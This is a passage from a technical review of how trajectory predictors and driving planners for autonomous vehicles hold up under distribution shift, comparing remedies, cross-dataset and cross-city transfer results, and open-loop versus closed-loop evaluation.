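They suspect that the method failed because the Waymo data includes pedestrians and cyclists, who often don't follow lanes. They also point out that a vehicle can keep to its lane and still hit something at a junction or in an unprotected turn. In their examples, the paths predicted by MTR with Frenet coordinates stayed in lanes better than those from the original MTR, but still included collisions.

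However, the two teams' methods differed slightly. Ye and colleagues replaced the ordinary coordinates with Frenet coordinates, whereas Stoler and colleagues, to get reasonable performance, gave the models both. A model that still receives ordinary coordinates can keep relying on them, so its input on a sharp bend may be as unfamiliar as before. Stoler and colleagues did not publish results for vehicles alone, which would show how much of the failure was due to pedestrians and cyclists.

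The method also had little to correct, because MTR's FDE was no higher on the held-out scenes than on the seen ones. The difficulty of the safety split therefore probably did not come from unfamiliar lane shapes. The cluster split that Stoler and colleagues built from the same Waymo data would be a better test of the modified method, but they report remedies only for the safety split.

### Training a model to avoid collisions

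The remedy in *SafeShift* has three parts. The first multiplies each agent's contribution to the training loss by its safety score, so an agent with a score of 10 counts five times as much as one with a score of 2. The second gives the model a safety score as an extra input. This has to be the score based on constant speed, because the recorded future isn't available at prediction time.

The third part is a loss that rewards confidence in the candidate trajectory that collides least with other agents' recorded paths. Suppose candidate A ends 0.5 m from the recorded endpoint but hits a cyclist, while candidate B stops 3 m short and hits nothing. MTR's original loss favours A because it is closer to the recording, and the new loss favours B. Stoler and colleagues train MTR on a weighted mixture of the two losses.

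| Model | Seen collision rate | Held-out collision rate | Held-out FDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTR | 0.044 | 0.100 | 1.59 m |
| MTR with remedy | 0.037 | 0.086 | 1.91 m |
| A-VRNN | 0.042 | 0.099 | 5.55 m |
| A-VRNN with remedy | 0.039 | 0.093 | 4.94 m |

On the held-out scenes, the remedy reduced MTR's collision rate by 14% and A-VRNN's by 6%. A-VRNN also became more accurate, but MTR's final displacement error (FDE) rose by 20%. Stoler and colleagues call this drop in accuracy slight, which understates it, and attribute it to the conflict between the two losses.

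To see which part was responsible, they trained one version of MTR with only the safety scores (as both weights and input) and another with only the collision loss.

| Version of MTR | Held-out collision rate | Change | Held-out FDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.100 | – | 1.59 m |
| Safety scores only | 0.103 | +3% | 1.61 m |
| Collision loss only | 0.093 | −7% | 1.92 m |
| Both | 0.086 | −14% | 1.91 m |

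The collision loss caused nearly all of the drop in accuracy. The scores did not help by themselves, but the full method reduced collisions twice as much as the collision loss did alone. With one training run per version, chance could explain some of this difference.

A lower collision rate doesn't always make a forecast better. A self-driving car's planner needs a warning if another driver is about to cause a crash, and a predictor trained to favour futures without collisions might give the crash too little confidence. Waymo's recordings contain too few crashes to show whether this happens.

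### Gated modules and a difficulty head

In *LongComp*, Stoler and colleagues added two components to MTR between its scene encoder and trajectory decoder. Together they add fewer than 100,000 parameters to the model's 2.5 million.

The first addition is a set of small neural networks, called modules, arranged in three layers of twelve. Another network, the gate, uses the compressed descriptions of the agent's ego and social contexts to set how much each module's output contributes to the next layer. For a junction turn with a car crossing, the gate could combine modules the model has used for turns with modules it has used for crossing traffic, even if the model never trained on the two together. However, the method doesn't force the modules to specialise in this way.

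The second addition, the difficulty head, predicts how large the Kalman filter's error will be after two, four and six seconds. Researchers can calculate the true error only from the recorded future, so it is a training target and not an input. To predict it, MTR has to detect signs that an agent is about to change its motion.

The table gives FDE in metres.

| Version | Closed-world seen | Closed-world held out | Open-world seen | Open-world held out |
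|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original MTR | 4.63 | 4.99 | 4.33 | 5.15 |
| Gated modules only | 4.63 | 4.94 | 4.41 | 5.13 |
| Difficulty head only | 4.37 | 4.85 | 4.52 | 5.17 |
| Both | 4.41 | 4.84 | 4.28 | 5.01 |

In the closed-world test, which pairs familiar contexts in new ways, the difficulty head produced almost all of the improvement. The modules were designed for this task but lowered the held-out error by only 5 cm. In the open-world test, where at least one context is new, neither addition made much difference alone, but together they lowered the error by 14 cm.

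### Which seen error should a gap start from?

Stoler and colleagues report that their method reduces the average gap from 5.0% to 2.8% in the closed-world test and from 14.7% to 11.5% in the open-world test. They calculate the reduced gaps by comparing the improved model's held-out error with the original model's seen error. In the closed-world test, for example, the improved model's FDE is 4.84 m on the held-out set, 4.5% above the original model's 4.63 m on the seen set.

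But the improved model's held-out FDE of 4.84 m is 9.8% higher than its FDE of 4.41 m on the seen set. The original model's gap was 7.8%, so by this calculation the gap has grown. Both descriptions are true because the method lowered the error on both sets, but by more on the seen set (0.22 m) than on the held-out set (0.15 m).

The same comparison is possible for the other two remedies.

| Remedy and measure | Original gap | Gap from the original model's seen error | Gap from the improved model's own seen error |
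|---|---|---|---|
| Frenet coordinates, HiVT, minADE | 12.5% | 3.1% | 1.6% |
| *SafeShift* remedy, MTR, collision rate | 127% | 95% | 132% |
| *SafeShift* remedy, A-VRNN, collision rate | 136% | 121% | 138% |
| *LongComp* remedy, closed-world FDE | 7.8% | 4.5% | 9.8% |
| *LongComp* remedy, open-world FDE | 19.0% | 15.6% | 17.1% |

Frenet coordinates made HiVT slightly worse on the seen domains, so its gap looks smaller when measured from its own seen error. The *SafeShift* remedy reduced collisions by about the same percentage on both sides of the split, so the gap from the model's own seen rate hardly changed. The models collided less overall but remained as sensitive to the shift. Only Frenet coordinates and the *LongComp* remedy in the open-world test clearly reduced the gap by both calculations.

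The simplest way to test whether a remedy helps in unfamiliar scenes is to compare a model's errors on the held-out set with and without it. In such comparisons, HiVT's minADE fell by 8%, MTR's collision rate by 14%, and the *LongComp* model's FDE by about 3% in both tests.

### Remedies built around the split's own variable

Each of the three remedies uses the property that defined its split. Many of the features used to build argoverse-shift describe lane shape, and its remedy, Frenet coordinates, removes lane shape from the trajectories. The *SafeShift* remedy uses the safety scores that were used to choose the held-out scenes. The *LongComp* remedy uses the ego and social contexts and the Kalman error, which together determined its split.

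Wang and colleagues describe another method, which prepares a predictor for a new place by measuring which way vehicles there tend to face, then rotating the training trajectories until their headings have the same distribution. This could help if the roads run in a different direction, but it would not help with a change in crowding. It also requires data from the new place in advance.

A company that knows its cars will meet sharper bends should use a method designed for them. But a good result on the matching split is little evidence of how the method will handle changes that nobody anticipated, and these are the reason for testing generalisation. *LongComp*, by Stoler and colleagues, observes that earlier remedies were often tailored to specific settings.

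Robust imitative planning is an exception, because it relies on disagreement between several networks and uses no information about which road layouts are missing. Navarro and colleagues say that researchers usually test each remedy on a different kind of shift, which makes the remedies hard to compare. Their ControlledShifts suite would allow a direct comparison, but they tested only standard models on it, without any remedies.

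### Switching to a simpler predictor

Some methods are not designed for any particular shift. *Adaptive Prediction Ensemble* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) combines a neural network with a formula that assumes constant velocity. A second network, the router, takes the scene and both predictions as input and picks the prediction it scores higher.

Li and colleagues train the router while the predictor is still training. For each training scene, they check which of the two predictions was closer to the recorded path and train the router to score that one higher. The predictor makes many mistakes early in training, so the router's training includes many bad predictions without needing unfamiliar scenes.

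The ensemble was tested on vehicles, both from Waymo to Argoverse and from Argoverse to Waymo. The table gives minADE, and its final column shows MTR trained and tested on the same dataset.

| Training → test | MTR | Constant velocity | Ensemble | MTR, trained on the test dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo → Argoverse | 6.85 m | 3.27 m | 3.05 m | 0.41 m |
| Argoverse → Waymo | 5.03 m | 6.57 m | 4.41 m | 0.75 m |

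The ensemble beat both of its component models in both directions, although which component was better depended on the direction. Its errors were still about six to seven times those of a model trained on the dataset being tested, because the router can only choose between two predictions and can't improve either. On familiar data the ensemble did slightly worse than MTR alone, because the router sometimes picks the worse prediction.

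Li and colleagues also tried switching to constant velocity whenever three copies of MTR disagreed. This gave errors of 4.19 m and 6.15 m, each larger than the error of the better predictor alone. Disagreement was a useful warning in CARNOVEL, but here it was a poor guide to which predictor to trust.

The ensemble might do much worse on some of the artificial splits. Constant velocity is likely to be a bad fallback in *SafeShift* and *LongComp*, because both select scenes or contexts where assuming steady motion leads to large errors. It should work better on the straight corridors of Environments.

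Another way to decide when to switch is to detect unfamiliar scenes directly. *Forecasting the Past* scores scenes by how strongly an error in forecasting already observed motion would change the model's output layer. De Vita and colleagues tested the score on several kinds of shift, including new cities, weather, turning patterns and unusual speeds. On the Shifts dataset, its AUROC was 71%, compared with 56% previously. This means that a randomly chosen shifted scene scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one 71% of the time, while guessing would achieve 50%. The score works across different shifts, but it would send many scenes to the wrong predictor.

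Routers can also choose between specialist models. *DeltaForge* (Wang, Poorsartep and Esfandiari, 2026) combined models for six driving domains, including Japanese cities, European motorway trucks and off-road vehicles. The combined model had an average minADE of 1.02 m, close to the 0.98 m of six separate specialists, and did better than a single model trained on all the data. But the router had trained on about 200 clips from each domain, so these results don't show that the system can handle an unknown domain.

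### Learning during the drive

A model can also keep learning after training ends. A few seconds after a prediction, the car's sensors have recorded what the other agents did, which provides the correct answer without human labelling.

*T4P* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2024) uses these delayed answers to update a trajectory predictor as it runs. It also trains the predictor to fill in hidden parts of trajectories and lanes, which allows the deeper layers to be adjusted without damaging what the predictor learned before. Each agent has its own small set of parameters, which can capture an individual driver's habits while the agent remains in view.

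Park and colleagues tested the method on six combinations of training and test dataset, drawn from nuScenes, Lyft, Waymo and INTERACTION. ADE fell in all six, by 12% to 72%. Average ADE fell from 0.96 to 0.42 m for three-second predictions and from 0.97 to 0.77 m for six-second predictions. Longer predictions may benefit less partly because the true path for each one becomes available later.

This breadth is encouraging, but most artificial splits can't fairly test a method that learns from the test data. Such a method needs consecutive observations from one drive, while a re-split typically contains separate scenes. In a nine-second Waymo scene with an eight-second future, the first prediction can be checked in full only when the scene ends. The results also mean something different, because the test data is no longer new to the model once it has learned from it.

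*Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (Fang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to planners that drive from camera images. The method compares the position the planner predicted for the car with the position the car reached, and also pushes the planner towards more confident object detection. It keeps an update only if the update would have improved the previous prediction. Each update changes about 0.11% of the parameters and takes 20 milliseconds.

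Under severe image corruption, such as fog or noise, the method on average recovered 36% of the lost position accuracy and reversed 30% of the increase in collision rate on nuScenes. It recovered only 9% of the loss in NAVSIM's composite score. The planner could adapt throughout each nuScenes scene but only once per NAVSIM sample, which may explain part of the difference. All of these shifts affect image quality, so the results don't show whether the method would help with unfamiliar roads or riskier traffic.

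### Better models are better on every split

General accuracy carries over to other splits more consistently than any specialised method has been shown to. In Navarro and colleagues' results, the five models rank in the same order by minFDE on the uniform test set and all three held-out sets. Wayformer has the lowest error, followed by AutoBot, MTR, SceneTransformer and Naive.

The differences between models are also large compared with the effects of the remedies. Wayformer's minFDE was 16% lower than MTR's on the held-out roads of Environments. By comparison, Frenet coordinates lowered HiVT's minFDE by 9% on argoverse-shift, and the additions in *LongComp* lowered MTR's by about 3%. The ranking of the models might change with a full-size MTR or on other data. It also depends on the measure, since AutoBot had the lowest collision rate on all three held-out sets.

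More varied training data can make a model more accurate in general. *PPT* (2024) describes pretraining on trajectories from automatic detection and tracking instead of human labelling. A model pretrained on such trajectories from nuScenes and then trained on the human labels did better on Waymo than one trained only on the labels. The paper attributes this to the noise and variety of the automatic trajectories, which expose the model to a wider range of behaviour without anyone having to specify which kind of shift it will face.

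## Do results on these splits carry over to new cities, other datasets and closed-loop driving?

In ControlledShifts, the more accurate models stayed more accurate on every held-out set, but all of those sets came from Waymo recordings, so it is less clear whether the ranking would hold under a shift that nobody designed, such as a new city. A direct test would rank the same models on an artificial split and on recordings from elsewhere. No published study appears to have done this, though one may exist. The closest is *Forecasting the Past*, in which De Vita and colleagues used both new cities and held-out manoeuvres, but they measured how well a detector recognises unfamiliar scenes, not how well different predictors perform on them.

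### Three models in both kinds of test

Navarro and colleagues tested three models that Feng and colleagues had already used in *UniTraj* in 2024, so the two studies can be compared indirectly. Feng and colleagues trained each model on one of three datasets and tested it on all three. The table gives Brier-FDE, which adds a confidence penalty to FDE.

| Training → test | AutoBot | Wayformer | MTR |
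|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes → nuScenes | 3.36 | 3.06 | 2.86 |
| Argoverse 2 → Argoverse 2 | 2.51 | 2.38 | 2.08 |
| Waymo → Waymo | 2.47 | 2.10 | 2.13 |
| nuScenes → Argoverse 2 | 4.48 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| nuScenes → Waymo | 6.89 | 7.16 | 7.38 |
| Argoverse 2 → nuScenes | 4.35 | 3.69 | 3.72 |
| Argoverse 2 → Waymo | 4.43 | 4.80 | 4.68 |
| Waymo → nuScenes | 3.73 | 3.12 | 3.10 |
| Waymo → Argoverse 2 | 3.23 | 3.60 | 3.63 |

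AutoBot had the highest error of the three models whenever the training and test data came from the same dataset, but the lowest in four of the six transfers between datasets. It was clearly the worst in the other two, where the test data was nuScenes. Accuracy on data similar to the training data therefore predicts accuracy on another dataset less reliably than it predicted accuracy on the held-out parts of Waymo.

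The models' relative sensitivity to shifts did not carry over either. AutoBot's minFDE rose by the largest percentage on all three ControlledShifts benchmarks, but its Brier-FDE rose the least from Waymo to Argoverse 2, by 31% compared with 71% for Wayformer and 70% for MTR. From Waymo to nuScenes, all three models' errors rose by about half.

This is weak evidence, because ControlledShifts used a smaller MTR and far fewer training scenes. Also, with only three models, two random rankings would be identical one time in six.

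*STEP* (2025) also reports a change in model rankings, this time on rounD, a dataset of drone recordings of German roundabouts. FJMP performed about as well as Wayformer when both were trained and tested on Argoverse 2, but much worse when the Argoverse-trained models were tested on rounD. A third model, ADAPT, was generally the best on rounD without further training. After fine-tuning on a small part of rounD, Wayformer tended to be the best, so the ranking also depends on whether a developer can collect some local data first.

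### What changes between datasets

When a model trained on one dataset does worse on another, the drop is realistic in that nobody chose the test scenes to be unfamiliar, but it has no single obvious cause. The table lists some of the differences between the three datasets in *UniTraj*.

| | nuScenes | Argoverse 2 | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past motion the model receives | 2 s | 5 s | about 1 s |
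| Future it predicts | 6 s | 6 s | 8 s |
| Distance between map points | about 1 m | 0.2 to 2 m | about 0.5 m |
| Training trajectories in *UniTraj* | 32,000 | 180,000 | 1,800,000 |
| Trajectories with Kalman difficulty below 10 m | 42% | 46% | 24% |

Feng and colleagues removed some of these differences. They used only vehicle trajectories, cut each one to two seconds of past and six of future, and spaced map points 0.5 m apart. They could not remove differences in how accurately the sensors and labelling software tracked each vehicle, or in how each company chose which scenes to publish.

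How researchers prepare the data may strongly affect the result. In the experiment by Li and colleagues described earlier, MTR's minADE on Argoverse was about 17 times as high after training on Waymo as after training on Argoverse. In *UniTraj*, MTR's Brier-FDE on Argoverse 2 was only 1.7 times as high. The difference in measures is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

Dataset size also affects transfer. Models trained on Waymo, by far the largest of the three datasets, transferred best, followed by those trained on Argoverse 2 and then nuScenes. To test whether size alone explained this, Feng and colleagues trained AutoBot on 30,000 samples from each dataset, and the order stayed the same on every test set. They attribute the remaining difference to variety, as Waymo has about twice the proportion of turns and fewer easy trajectories.

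### From Argoverse 2 to Waymo and back

Yao, Goehring and Reichardt (2025), in *Beyond In-Distribution Performance*, went further in making two datasets comparable, and asked which kinds of model transfer best. They converted Argoverse 2 and Waymo to the same task, predicting 4.1 seconds of future motion from five seconds of past motion. The maps kept only lane centrelines and crosswalks, because other details were missing from one dataset. Each scene had one target agent, never the ego vehicle, that the sensors had observed throughout. This left about 200,000 training scenes from Argoverse 2 and 472,000 from Waymo.

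Yao and colleagues tested three predictors. QCNet, with 7.6 million parameters, and FMAE, with 1.9 million, represent a trajectory as a series of points. EP, their own model, has 345,000 parameters and represents a trajectory as a polynomial, a smooth curve defined by a few coefficients. Storing 41 points on a map takes 82 numbers, while a cubic curve for each of the two coordinates takes eight in total. The curve can't follow every small jump in a recorded position, so EP is less able to learn the measurement noise of one dataset.

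The models also differ in how they learn from the other agents in a scene. FMAE's method makes a single prediction for each of them and gives more weight to the target agent. QCNet's method treats all agents alike and makes several predictions for each. Yao and colleagues trained one version of EP with FMAE's method (EP-F) and another with QCNet's (EP-Q).

The table shows minFDE in metres. Its third column adds the published rise in error to the published error on Waymo.

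| Model | Waymo → Waymo | Waymo → Argoverse 2 | Rise | Argoverse 2 → Argoverse 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QCNet | 0.70 | 1.21 | 74% | 0.70 |
| FMAE | 0.83 | 1.37 | 65% | 0.79 |
| EP-F | 0.83 | 1.33 | 62% | 0.87 |
| EP-Q | 0.80 | 1.20 | 49% | 0.92 |

EP-Q's error rose the least and was the lowest on the unfamiliar dataset. It beat QCNet by about 8 cm on minADE (0.61 against 0.70 m) but by less than 2 cm on minFDE. This is a good result for a model with less than a twentieth of QCNet's parameters. However, QCNet was at a disadvantage because it ran out of memory on Waymo's complex scenes and could process only the nearest 50 agents and 80 map elements.

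The last column comes from models that trained on the same kind of scenes as the test, so it helps separate the effect of training data from the difficulty of the test scenes. QCNet's error on Argoverse 2 was 0.51 m lower when it had trained on Argoverse 2, which accounts for almost all of its 0.52 m rise. For EP-Q, the difference was 0.27 m of a 0.39 m rise. Changing the training data therefore had a large effect here, whereas *SafeShift*'s published results show no clear sign of one. But changing the training data here also meant changing the sensors, labelling and maps, as well as the traffic.

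### Why more training data seemed to make transfer worse

Yao and colleagues expected models trained on the larger Waymo dataset to transfer better, but found the opposite. When they scored only EP-Q's most confident prediction, the model trained on Argoverse 2 had a 2% lower ADE on Waymo than on its own test set, while the model trained on Waymo had a 78% higher ADE on Argoverse 2 than on its own. These four errors look different when we compare the two models on the same test set.

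| Test data | EP-Q trained on Argoverse 2 | EP-Q trained on Waymo | Cost of training on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argoverse 2 | 1.16 m | 1.46 m | 26% |
| Waymo | 1.14 m | 0.82 m | 39% |

The model trained on Argoverse 2 appeared to lose no accuracy on Waymo because the converted Waymo scenes are easier. Its error on those scenes was still 39% higher than that of a model trained on Waymo. Part of this gap is probably due to the Waymo model having more than twice as many training scenes. These figures do not show that training on Waymo makes EP-Q less robust.

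Yao and colleagues suggest that the Waymo scenes became easier because making the two datasets comparable meant giving the model five seconds of past motion. Waymo chose its scenes so that something interesting happens after the first 1.1 seconds, so the braking or turning may already be over when a prediction begins at five seconds. Consistent with this, they found that agents deviated less from constant-velocity motion after five seconds than after 1.1. A second possible reason is that Waymo's positions contain less noise than Argoverse's. Yao and colleagues leave open how much each contributes.

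Their results on training methods also depend on the choice of measure. When QCNet learned from all agents instead of only the target, its minADE gap rose from 88% to 102%, which they describe as worse robustness. But its error on Argoverse 2 fell from about 0.74 to 0.70 m. The percentage gap grew because the error on Waymo fell by a similar amount from a lower starting point.

### Predicting which datasets will transfer

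Westny, Axelsson and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings*, tested transfer on a much larger scale. They trained a reduced version of QCNet on each of 24 datasets and tested it on the other 23, which gives 552 pairs. They then tested whether the similarity of two datasets predicts the error.

To measure similarity, they trained a separate neural network to compress each agent's motion into 32 numbers, and described each dataset by a normal distribution over these numbers. They compared distributions by their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which shows how badly one distribution covers another. For a single number with the same mean in both datasets, it is

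D(test ‖ training) = ln(σ_training / σ_test) + σ_test² / (2σ_training²) − ½,

where σ is the standard deviation. If the training data varies five times as much as the test data, the divergence is 1.1. If the test data varies five times as much as the training data, it is 10.4. This asymmetry is useful because a model trained on varied traffic may cope with uniform traffic, while the reverse is less likely. The divergence is 358 when Waymo has to cover nuScenes but 36,602 when nuScenes has to cover Waymo, which fits the results in *UniTraj*.

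Across the 552 pairs, the rank correlation between divergence and minADE was 0.81, where 1 would mean identical order. Simply comparing average speeds gave 0.62. Scene content is therefore quite useful for predicting how well a model will transfer, which supports splitting data by content.

However, the 24 datasets range from pedestrians outside a hotel to cars on German motorways, and such extremes are easy to tell apart. The correlation might be lower among city driving datasets alone. Westny and colleagues also compared the divergence with the raw error, so some of the correlation may arise because some datasets are difficult for every model. Since they tested only one predictor, their results do not show whether the ranking of models stays the same.

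### Different cities and different hours

Some recorded shifts keep the sensors and the labelling method constant. In one experiment, Feng and colleagues took 10,000 samples from each of three cities in nuPlan, a planning dataset, and trained AutoBot on one city at a time. The table gives AutoBot's Brier-FDE.

| Training city | Tested in Pittsburgh | Tested in Boston | Tested in Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
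| Pittsburgh | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Boston | 4.1 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| Singapore | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.1 |

Every model did best in its own city, but how much worse it did elsewhere depended heavily on the direction of transfer. The Pittsburgh model's error in Boston was 23% higher than the local model's, while the Boston model's error in Pittsburgh was 71% higher than the local model's. Feng and colleagues attribute the Singapore model's poor average to the city's left-hand traffic. That probably contributes, but the Boston model had a lower error in Singapore than in Pittsburgh, even though Boston and Pittsburgh both drive on the right.

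In *INT2*, Yan, Li and colleagues kept even the roads constant. They used cameras and laser scanners on poles to record 612,000 one-minute scenes at 16 intersections in one large city, and treated rush hour and quieter hours as two domains. They argue that in other datasets the map changes from scene to scene, so it is hard to tell whether two scenes belong to the same domain. Because the intersections in *INT2* are fixed, a change in the map can't explain a rise in error.

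A split by time of day still combines several changes. At rush hour there are more road users, they move more slowly, and more of them may be commuters who know the junction. Vehicles also hide one another more often, so the automatic labels are probably less accurate. The shift could be partly conditional, if a driver in a hurry accepts a gap that the same driver would leave at noon. Yan and colleagues used rush hour and quieter hours as the two domains to test M2I, a model that predicts the motion of pairs of interacting agents. A useful addition would be to hold out the scenes with the most agents and compare the drop in performance with the drop between rush hour and quieter hours.

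### Why a low prediction error need not mean good driving

Open-loop scores don't measure how a planner's mistakes add up in closed-loop driving. Suppose planner A drifts 0.2 m to the left every second, and planner B drives 1 m/s more slowly than the recorded driver. If an open-loop test restarts both from the recorded position every second, A's error at the end of each second is 0.2 m and B's is 1 m, so A looks five times as accurate. After five seconds of closed-loop driving, A is 1 m too far left if it doesn't correct itself, which puts an average car partly outside its lane, while B only arrives a little late.

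A better predictor may not help a planner. Wang and colleagues point out that benchmarks usually give predictors perfect information about the past, whereas a car's sensors make mistakes. The planner also has to be able to use the predictions, and a benchmark that scores only predictions doesn't test this.

In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023), Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues showed on nuPlan that a planner could get a high open-loop score by following a lane's centreline while largely ignoring other road users. Löwens, Funke and Condurache cite this early result in *Driving on Memory* (2026).

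Löwens and colleagues ran a similar experiment with DrivoR, a planner that drives from camera images. They replaced its current images with stored information from earlier drives past the same place. The altered planner receives information about the road and the car's initial speed and acceleration, but not about current traffic. They tested both versions in RealEngine, a simulator that generates realistic camera views from recorded scenes. Scores are out of 100.

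| Test in RealEngine | With cameras | With memories only |
|---|---|---|
| Open-loop | 86.6 | 87.1 |
| Closed-loop | 88.2 | 72.3 |
| Safety test with added road users | 53.8 | 28.1 |

A planner that couldn't see other cars scored as highly on the open-loop test as one that could. RealEngine's basic tests use only 14 scenes, but the pattern was similar elsewhere. On the NAVSIM benchmark, where a planner makes a single four-second plan, the scores were 93.7 with cameras and 91.1 with memories. On the longer closed-loop routes of Bench2Drive, the success rate fell from 30.5% to 9.5%. Löwens and colleagues explain that the car's initial motion often shows whether the recorded driver had already begun to brake, and continuing to brake may be enough over four seconds.

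Closed-loop tests are not always demanding. On HUGSIM, another closed-loop benchmark, the scores were 36.4 and 32.2, probably because its scenarios come from 12 mostly straight routes.

A closed-loop test can also show differences in driving style. *WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark of motorway work zones, compares two planners in closed loop. Their overall scores differed by only 0.02, but one made more progress by driving aggressively and the other committed fewer infractions. Open-loop replay can't show this difference, because the recording determines how far the car gets.

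Two tests based on nuPlan combine closed-loop driving with deliberately difficult scenes. interPlan (2024) alters recorded scenes, for example by adding an obstacle that the car has to pass. Test14-hard selects scenes on which an existing rule-based planner did badly, much as LongComp used the errors of a simple filter to choose its held-out contexts. A low score on Test14-hard may therefore reflect difficult scenes more than unfamiliar ones. The selection also puts that rule-based planner at a disadvantage against other planners.

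### Planners in cities they have not trained in

Two recent studies removed Pittsburgh from planners' training data and reached opposite results. Löwens and colleagues found that DrivoR's score on Pittsburgh scenes rose from 39.0 to 42.7, and concluded that memorised places are unlikely to explain its performance. Poh and colleagues did the same with two other planners, DiffusionDrive and LTF, and both lost about 11 points on Pittsburgh scenes but less than one point in the other cities. A planner without sensors, which can't recognise a street, also lost 3.3 points in Pittsburgh, so the loss was not entirely due to memorised places.

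The studies used different planners, but this is probably not the whole explanation. When Poh and colleagues divided all four cities into separate regions, DrivoR also did worse in places its training drives had not passed, especially in Pittsburgh. The test scenes may matter more. Löwens and colleagues used a score that includes artificial camera views away from the recorded path, while Poh and colleagues used only recorded images. Remembering a street may help a planner less when the camera views it from an unusual position. Poh and colleagues leave this question open.

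Löwens and colleagues also held out two Bench2Drive towns, and DrivoR's success rate there rose from 24.1% to 27.7%. The test was closed-loop, so the result is relevant to driving, but the training data still included ten other simulated towns, which may have had similar roads.

The four planners that Poh and colleagues tested kept the same order after training on the regional split, although the gaps between their scores changed. DiffusionDrive's lead over LTF shrank from 6.4 to 4.2 points, and DrivoR's lead over DiffusionDrive grew from 5.7 to 8.3. The initial gaps were large enough that a change of order was unlikely, so the result doesn't show that closely matched planners would keep their order.

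Training in more cities seems to help. *To Route or to Adapt?* (2026) reports fine-tuning a planner on three nuPlan cities and testing it on the fourth. With Singapore as the test city, this reduced the sideways error from 8.64 to 5.60 m, despite the change to left-hand traffic. But 5.60 m is still wider than a lane, and the test was open-loop.

*Dash2Sim* (2026) tests planners in closed loop on work zones in 17 cities, reconstructed from dashcam videos. Its developers trained the planner PlanTF on data from one city, then three, five, ten and finally all 17. PlanTF's performance improved as they added cities, and ten were enough for most of the gain. Each step also added data, so the variety of cities may not be the only cause. Removing all moving road users from the scenes hardly changed the planners' scores, so the main difficulty was the unusual road layout. CARNOVEL tests this kind of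 shift in simulated towns.

Researchers can also divide the map of a real city into training and test areas and run the test in closed loop. *Learning Direct Control Policies with Flow Matching for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a planner trained on urban streets, roundabouts and intersections in Parma, then tested in 100 closed-loop drives on motorway sections and urban roads in other parts of the map. The other road users are simulated, so a test like this includes closed-loop driving but not recorded behaviour.

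### Stand-ins or rearrangements?

The case for using artificial splits as stand-ins for real transfers is that they vary properties that also matter in those transfers. Similarity in motion predicts how well a model transfers between datasets, more varied data helps even when the amount is the same, and road layout was the main difficulty in the work zones. Developers can therefore use a re-split to get some indication of whether their model depends on dense maps or calm traffic before they send a car to another city.

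Results on these splits may not carry over, because a re-split only rearranges what one company has already recorded. The Environments benchmark raised minFDE by an average of 13%, while moving from Waymo to Argoverse 2 raised the Brier-FDE of the three models in *UniTraj* by 31% to 71%. The reversal in AutoBot's results also suggests that a model can be sensitive to one kind of shift and fairly robust to another.

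But some of the larger drop between datasets would not affect a company that uses the same sensors and mapping software in every city. For that company, a held-out city from its own recordings is a closer test of how its system will do in a new city than an artificial split or another company's dataset. Even this test needs several cities, because the drop was 23% from Pittsburgh to Boston and 71% from Boston to Pittsburgh.

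On present evidence, artificial splits are more useful for finding possible weaknesses than for choosing the model that will do best elsewhere. nuPlan would be a good dataset for testing whether they can help with that choice, because it covers four cities in one format. Researchers could train models on the seen scenes from three cities, then rank them twice, once on the held-out scenes from those cities and once on the fourth city. With five models, two random rankings would match exactly one time in 120, compared with one in six for three models, so a match would be stronger evidence that the splits predict which models do best in a new city.
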